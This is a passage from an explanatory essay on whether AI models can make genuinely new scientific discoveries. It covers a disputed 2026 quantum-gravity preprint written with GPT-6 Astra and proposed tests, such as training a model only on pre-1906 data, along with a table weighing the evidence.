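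A case from November 2026 shows how hard it is to recognise success. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint, written after extensive work with GPT-6 Astra, on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the preprint describes gravity in empty space and claims finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems caused by the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt.

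Correct calculations wouldn't make the theory true. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that explaining a known fact counts for less than predicting a new one. Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that starlight would bend near the Sun by twice the Newtonian estimate, which observations during the 1919 eclipse later confirmed. Sceptics would find it very hard to explain away a theory that came mainly from a machine and made a successful prediction of this kind.

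### What would embarrass each side

The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a model, trained on data up to 1906 with no later material mixed in, that found the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and used it to predict that gravity bends light, without being asked a leading question. If sceptics still said that the model had only rearranged human ideas, they would have to say the same of Einstein.

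It would count strongly against the defenders' view if large models with clean data and access to experiments repeatedly failed to reproduce historical discoveries while still getting nearly full marks on set problems. It would also count against their view if the 2026 successes in mathematics stopped once models had solved the problems that known methods can solve, or if the most impressive results turned out to come from people's unpublished drafts.

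Defenders can always explain a failure by saying that the model was too small, and sceptics can always find some older idea that resembles the machine's new one. The two sides could rule out these excuses by agreeing before the test on how large the model should be and what would count as new. Judges could also compare the machine's ideas with those of human scientists without knowing which were which.

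| Possible observation | Prediction if data set a ceiling | Prediction if they don't | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers a question that had defeated people | Never, or only with known methods | More and more often | It has happened in mathematics; experts still disagree about how new the ideas are |
| A system discovers unfamiliar laws by experiment | Only laws that fit concepts it already has | Also laws that need new concepts | GPT-5.5 found all five laws of one invented world, perhaps in familiar terms |
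| Models trained on old text get better at later ideas as they grow | Scores level off at small changes to examples | Scores keep rising | Slow improvement on very simple Python programs |
| A large model with data up to 1906 finds the basis of general relativity | No, whatever its size | Yes, at some size, perhaps with experiments | Only small models have tried anything similar |
| A model picks its own research problems, and experts later find them fruitful | Only by copying current fashions | Its choices improve with experience | Physicists report that models lack this judgement |
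| A machine's theory predicts a surprising fact about nature that experiments confirm | Only if a person supplied the main idea | Eventually | No AI discovery in Category C by July; the November preprint is disputed and untested |
| Large models fail the Einstein test on many discoveries despite clean data and experiments | Expected | Very unlikely | Nobody has enough old text to train such a model |
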